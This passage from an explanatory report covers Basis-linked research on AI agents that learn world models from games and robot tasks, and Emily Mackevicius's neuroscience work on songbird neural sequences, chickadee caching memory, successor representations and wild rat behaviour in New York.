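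This is strong evidence against the view that present methods cannot learn by experiment. Astra explored games it had not seen before, worked out how they behaved, and needed less experience with them than most people do. Basis's milder claim that current systems "struggle" to discover world models now looks out of date for small games with fixed rules, but it may still hold elsewhere. The ARC-AGI-3 games have definite goals and no chance events, whereas AutumnBench includes chance and requires agents to notice when a rule has changed. The newest model in Warrier and colleagues' AutumnBench results is Opus 4.6, so they do not yet show whether Astra still struggles with these tasks.

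Ellis and Tavares's preference for learning from little data is harder to judge. Astra learned each game from little experience, but only after training on an enormous amount of other data, far more than people need. The result shows that a general model can acquire this skill, but not whether there is a way to acquire it with less data.

Their belief in symbolic models has held up better. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording objects, controls and planned moves almost as lines of code. In a separate setup where it could run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added modules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. This program is close to what Basis hoped to build, but Astra wrote it without a language designed for the purpose.

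Two results suggest that good notation is not enough. Astra did much worse when it could keep only its written notes, so its hidden reasoning must have contained something important, in whatever form. Warrier and colleagues also tested an agent that had the actual Autumn program for every world, so it had no rules left to discover. It still scored well below people on all three types of task. Its methods were crude, and it planned at most ten moves ahead, but the result suggests that an agent must be able to reason with a correct world model to benefit from having one.

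### From grids to robots

A robot has a harder problem than an agent on a grid, because its camera produces far more detail than any plan needs. A planner works better with a short list of *predicates*, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "the cup is on the table". *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presented an algorithm that invents its own predicates as the robot gains experience, and uses them to learn an abstract world model. The predicates combine symbolic rules with neural networks. Li and colleagues recommended something similar after the ARC experiments, a programming language whose basic parts are not purely symbolic.

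The team, which included Ellis and Tenenbaum, tested the method in five simulated robot settings. It needed less experience and handled unfamiliar tasks better than the alternatives, which included planning directly with a vision-language model. A follow-up, *ExoPredicator* (2025), extended the approach to worlds that change over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes candidate predicates, and the algorithm keeps a set that helps a planner find, with less computation, plans similar to successful demonstrations. A general-purpose model therefore suggests the building blocks that people had to supply in AutumnSynth, although the paper simplifies object recognition to concentrate on learning the world model.

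The MARA project is also developing a robot counterpart to AutumnBench, the *Robot Model Discovery Benchmark*, for agents that must find out for themselves how their actions affect their surroundings. Its environments include Domino, Circuit and Boil.

The ARIA-funded project R-ADA concerns the design of robots as well as their control. *Research Scientist, Robotics*, another Basis job advertisement, gives the project's full name as "Rational Automated Design Agent" and describes a role developing robotic control systems and working with experts across R-ADA and MARA. The two projects overlap because a design agent also needs a world model. To choose between two grippers, for example, it has to predict how each would handle an object before anyone has built either.

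## What did Emily Mackevicius bring from neuroscience?

From her research on birds, Mackevicius brought methods for finding patterns in messy recordings, and a mathematical account of how an animal might predict where it will go next.

### How a young finch builds a song

A young male zebra finch begins by babbling. At about eight weeks old, he starts to repeat one rough sound called a protosyllable, which lasts about a tenth of a second. He then develops several distinct syllables and eventually sings them in a fixed order. In adults, a brain area called HVC controls the timing. Most of the neurons that send signals out of HVC fire one brief burst at one point in the song, so they fire one after another.

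*Growth and splitting of neural sequences in songbird vocal development* (Okubo, Mackevicius and colleagues, 2015), from Michale Fee's lab at MIT, examines how these sequences form. The team recorded 1,149 neurons in 35 birds, nearly all of them juveniles. In babbling birds, about half of the neurons fired at a consistent time relative to the start of a sound, but only 3 of 39 fired rhythmically. In birds with a protosyllable, 70 of 135 fired rhythmically. Different neurons fired at different moments, together covering almost the whole protosyllable and the gap after it.

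The team also found that one sequence could split into two. In one bird, the protosyllable turned into two syllables. At first, 22 of the 105 neurons active during those syllables fired in both, at about the same point in each. Weeks later, only 10 of 100 did. Okubo and colleagues compare this to evolution, in which a duplicated gene can acquire a new function. A copied sequence already coordinates singing with breathing, which gives the new syllable a head start.

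Mackevicius and Hannah Payne led the work on a simulation of this process. The simulated neurons start with random connections. A few of them, the seed neurons, receive a signal from outside at the start of each syllable, but at first the activity soon dies out. A connection then grows stronger when one neuron fires just before the next, and connections compete, so no neuron can keep all its connections strong. With repetition, a chain grows from the seed neurons until its activity lasts for the whole protosyllable. If the seed neurons are then divided into two groups that are activated alternately, and inhibition and competition increase, the chain splits in two.

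The simulation matches the recordings well, but the team itself divided the seed neurons, so the simulation cannot explain what divides them in a real bird. The recordings also came from different neurons at different ages, so nobody watched a particular chain split. Later work supports the idea that HVC generates the sequence. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), adult birds could finish their song without patterned input from the best-known pathways into HVC.

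### Finding sequences without a song to go by

Mackevicius and her colleagues had suggested that hearing an adult sing might determine how many neural sequences form and how long they last. *Self-organization of songbird neural sequences during social isolation* (Mackevicius, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with eight male zebra finches that had never heard a song. The team had foster mothers raise them, since female zebra finches do not sing, and then housed each male alone in a soundproof chamber. A ninth bird learned to sing from his father as usual. The team recorded activity in HVC with miniature microscopes and a protein that glows when a neuron is active.

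Researchers usually find sequences by lining up the neural recording with a repeated syllable. The isolated birds' songs were too variable for that, so the team used seqNMF, a method it had built to find sequences in the neural data alone. The method approximates the recording as a few short patterns, each replayed at certain times:

X(n, t) ≈ Σₖ Σ_ℓ Wₖ(n, ℓ) Hₖ(t − ℓ)

X(n, t) is the activity of neuron n at time t. Wₖ is the kth pattern, which gives each neuron's activity ℓ steps after the pattern starts. Hₖ records when that pattern occurs and how strongly. For example, suppose three neurons fire in order at steps 1, 2 and 3, and again at steps 11, 12 and 13. A single pattern that starts at steps 1 and 11 reproduces all six firings.

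Two identical patterns at half strength would fit just as well, and a researcher might wrongly count two sequences. The method therefore looks for the W and H that minimize

(error in reconstructing X) + λ × (overlap between patterns)

The second term grows when two patterns account for the same activity, and λ, which the user has to choose, sets how much weight that term gets. Mackevicius and colleagues looked for a value at which the two terms roughly balanced, then ran the method from 25 random starting points to check that it kept finding the same patterns. *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience* (Mackevicius, Bahle and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier test on recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation. The method found sequences that matched the ones researchers had worked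 out by hand from the animals' behavior.

In the isolated finches, seqNMF found sequences that could not have come from a tutor, so the team's earlier suggestion was at least partly wrong. But the sequences were less orderly than usual. They accounted for 27% of the neural activity on average, compared with 46% in the normally tutored bird, and sometimes broke off in the middle of a syllable. The team imaged only one tutored bird, so these figures give just a rough idea of the difference.

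### Why some birds could still learn

The team then let the isolated birds hear an adult sing. Four learned part of the song and four did not. Recordings made before the birds heard the adult differed between the two groups.

| Before tutoring | Learned | Did not learn | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sequences | 2 | 3.25 | 0.029 |
| Link between sequences and song | 0.20 s | 0.55 s | 0.0034 |
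| Rhythmic repetition | 0.125 | 0.244 | 0.018 |
| Age at first tutoring | 60.5 days | 78.75 days | 0.11 |

Mackevicius and colleagues suggest that sequences already tied closely to a bird's own song may interfere with learning a new one. Age is a plausible rival explanation, because finches learn songs less well after about 65 days and the birds that failed were 18 days older on average. The age difference is not statistically significant, but eight birds are too few to rule one out. The two smallest p-values must also come from treating sequences, rather than birds, as separate cases, because comparing four birds with four cannot produce a p-value below about 0.029. The best evidence against the age explanation comes from two brothers. One had clear sequences at 61 days and failed to learn, while the other had less mature sequences at 64 days and succeeded.

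The birds that learned produced a new syllable within a day or two. The neurons behind it had already been firing in a somewhat similar order before tutoring, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.45. These correlations were above chance in all four birds when the team compared them with data in which the timing was scrambled, but clearly so in only two when it scrambled the neurons' identities instead. The team calls such sequences "latent" and proposes that the brain first builds a stable series of moments and later attaches an action to each. This is an appealing explanation for fast learning, but it needs to be tested in more birds.

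### How a chickadee marks a hidden seed

At Columbia, Mackevicius joined Dmitriy Aronov's lab, which studies birds that hide food and come back for it. A chickadee hides a particular seed only once, whereas a finch practices his song thousands of times a day. Observers have to infer what a bird remembers from where it searches. *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds* (2022) warns that a bird may also find food by searching opportunistically or because it prefers one part of the arena.

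In 2024 Chettih, Mackevicius, Hale and Aronov published recordings from the hippocampus of chickadees as they hid and retrieved sunflower seeds. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* (2026) describes the arena as a grid of identical sites, each with a perch and a compartment behind a rubber flap. When a bird hid a seed, a few hippocampal neurons fired in a pattern specific to that cache, which the team called a barcode. Nearly the same barcode returned when the bird retrieved the seed. Many hippocampal neurons respond to location, but a neuron that fires on every visit to a site cannot by itself mark the one visit when the bird hid a seed there, as a barcode can.

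It is less clear that barcodes help a bird decide where to look. Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, point out that the barcode seems to return only once the bird has started to retrieve the seed. This looks more like remembering a hiding place on seeing it than recalling a list of hiding places from across the arena.

### Predicting the next place

To choose where to go, an animal needs some idea of where each move leads. The *successor representation* is one way to store this. For each pair of places, it records the expected number of future visits to the second place when starting from the first, with later visits counting for less:

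M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

Here s₀ is the starting place, sₜ is the place after t steps, and the 1(…) term equals one if that place is s′ and zero otherwise. The discount γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a bird always goes from A to B to C and then stops, and γ is 0.5. If it starts at A, being at A counts 1, reaching B after one step counts 0.5, and reaching C after two steps counts 0.25.

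*Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (2025) describes this as a world model that an animal can plan with. The animal multiplies each entry by the reward at that place and adds up the results. Food worth 8 at C makes A worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the food moves to B, A is immediately worth 4, because the bird does not have to relearn the map.

A fairly simple circuit could do this calculation. If each place has a neuron, and A connects to B and B to C with strength 0.5, then activating A at level 1 gives B 0.5 and C 0.25. Mackevicius co-wrote *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation* (Fang, Aronov and colleagues, 2023), which showed that a recurrent network, in which neurons feed signals to one another, computes the successor representation when its connections match the probabilities of moving between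 places. The network can learn those connections by strengthening links between neurons that fire in succession, much as the simulated finch brain built its chains.

Other models correct the predictions directly. In *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026), the update after a move from A to B compares the old prediction at A with a new one, which is A itself plus the discounted prediction at B. Even at the fastest learning rate, a bird that starts with no predictions needs three trips before C appears in its prediction at A, because the information moves back one place per trip. A network that learns the links could in principle learn both A to B and B to C on the first trip, then work out from them that A leads to C.

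### Inferring what foragers respond to

The successor representation paper lists Basis among its affiliations, and Basis counts the subject among the earlier research its technology draws on. Mackevicius's Collaborative Intelligent Systems group has the broader aim of building open-source tools that scientists, policymakers and the public can use to reason about how groups work together, in people and other species.

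The group's first paper on the subject, *Linking cognitive strategy, neural mechanism, and movement statistics in group foraging behaviors* (2024), is about animals looking for food. In a summary of it, Urbaniak, Marjorie Xie and Mackevicius argue that researchers in different fields often describe the same behavior in different words. A cognitive scientist might say that an animal values food, a neuroscientist that its brain computes a predictive map of where food is, and a statistician that food is a good predictor of where the animal will move. The team derived mathematical equivalences between these descriptions, so a statistical model fitted to movements can also be used to estimate what the animal values.

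For example, suppose a sparrow chooses among nearby patches of ground, and each patch has a score of a × (food) + b × (other birds). Fitting a and b to the sparrow's movements estimates how much it cares about food and company. The team tested its approach on simulated animals and on existing locust recordings, where it reproduced an earlier finding that locusts take account of what other locusts are doing. The team also filmed small birds in parks, including sparrows and chickadees, and compared how close they preferred to stay to one another.

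### Recording rats in New York

Peterson, a postdoctoral fellow at Basis, helped study the same questions in a harder setting. For *Computational Urban Ecology of New York City Rats* (2025), Peterson, Batenkov and colleagues spent July 2024 recording wild rats in Manhattan at the Union Square subway station, a wooded part of Central Park and a street corner in Harlem. They used thermal cameras to see the rats in the dark and microphones that pick up calls too high for people to hear. They also turned ordinary video into 3D models of the sites, which can show where a rat has shelter and where it is in the open.

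The team trained a detection program on 40 hand-labeled frames of thermal video. It scored 98.1% on a standard measure of accuracy, but the test used only ten more frames from the same video. Judging the animals' size was harder, because a rat near the camera looks bigger than one far away. The team wrote a program in Pyro in which rats of unknown size wander over flat ground in front of a tilted camera, then searched for the sizes and camera angle that best fit the video. Tavares had described the same kind of reasoning, from an image back to a scene, in 2015.

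Ten minutes of video produced 201 tracks, though one rat could leave the frame and return as a new track. Larger rats moved faster and were more likely to take part in moments of coordinated movement. The second finding may be partly a result of how the team identified those moments, which was by counting how many rats were moving above a certain speed. Larger rats would pass that threshold more often even if each ignored the others.

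The sound recordings were more surprising. In laboratories, rats usually make calls at around 22 kilohertz when something is wrong, and studies have found that these calls suppress feeding. In Manhattan, however, one rat made a long series of them while foraging inside a trash bag. Peterson and colleagues mention a theory that the calls signal possible danger in unpredictable places, which would fit a city sidewalk. The wild calls were also consistently shorter than those in earlier studies. Mackevicius told Scientific American, for *New York City's Rats Have a Secret Nightlife*, that rats have a "kind of secret language". Peterson and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, writing that more recordings are needed before anyone makes firm claims about what the calls do.

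### Can movement reveal a strategy?

Movement data can show what an animal responds to, provided the possible influences vary separately. If other birds always gather where the food is, tracking cannot separate a from b in the sparrow example. Learning how the animal makes its choice is harder. The equivalences that Urbaniak, Xie and Mackevicius derived are useful for translating between theories, but movement data cannot distinguish theories that predict the same movements.

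Groups add another difficulty because a flock could find a good route in more than one way. Banerjee, Francisco and Kao (2026) note in *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons* that it could follow an experienced leader or simply average its members' errors. They looked for the least demanding mechanism that would reproduce the experimental results. A good match shows that a simple rule would be enough, but the pigeons may still be doing something cleverer.

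Basis's researchers have become more cautious about inferring cognitive strategies from observation. In 2024 Urbaniak, Xie and Mackevicius wrote that their framework let them do this. A year later, Peterson and colleagues wrote that the question of which strategies city rats use "remains open". They think that enough data from different conditions might answer it, and want to tag individual rats and monitor fixed sites for long periods. Their follow-up, *Toward Multimodal Models of Animal Communication* (2025), proposes models that combine several kinds of recording and could apply to any species. In The Transmitter's *Hitting city streets to record rat behaviors*, Peterson described work on software that would label burrows, fences and food automatically, so that the team could relate a rat's movements to its surroundings.

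More recordings may still not be enough to tell whether rats are following scent or memory. Rats nearly always take the same routes to food, probably by following scent, though a rat that remembered the way would leave the same track. Researchers could test this by moving the food or washing away the scent, but the New York study was observational.
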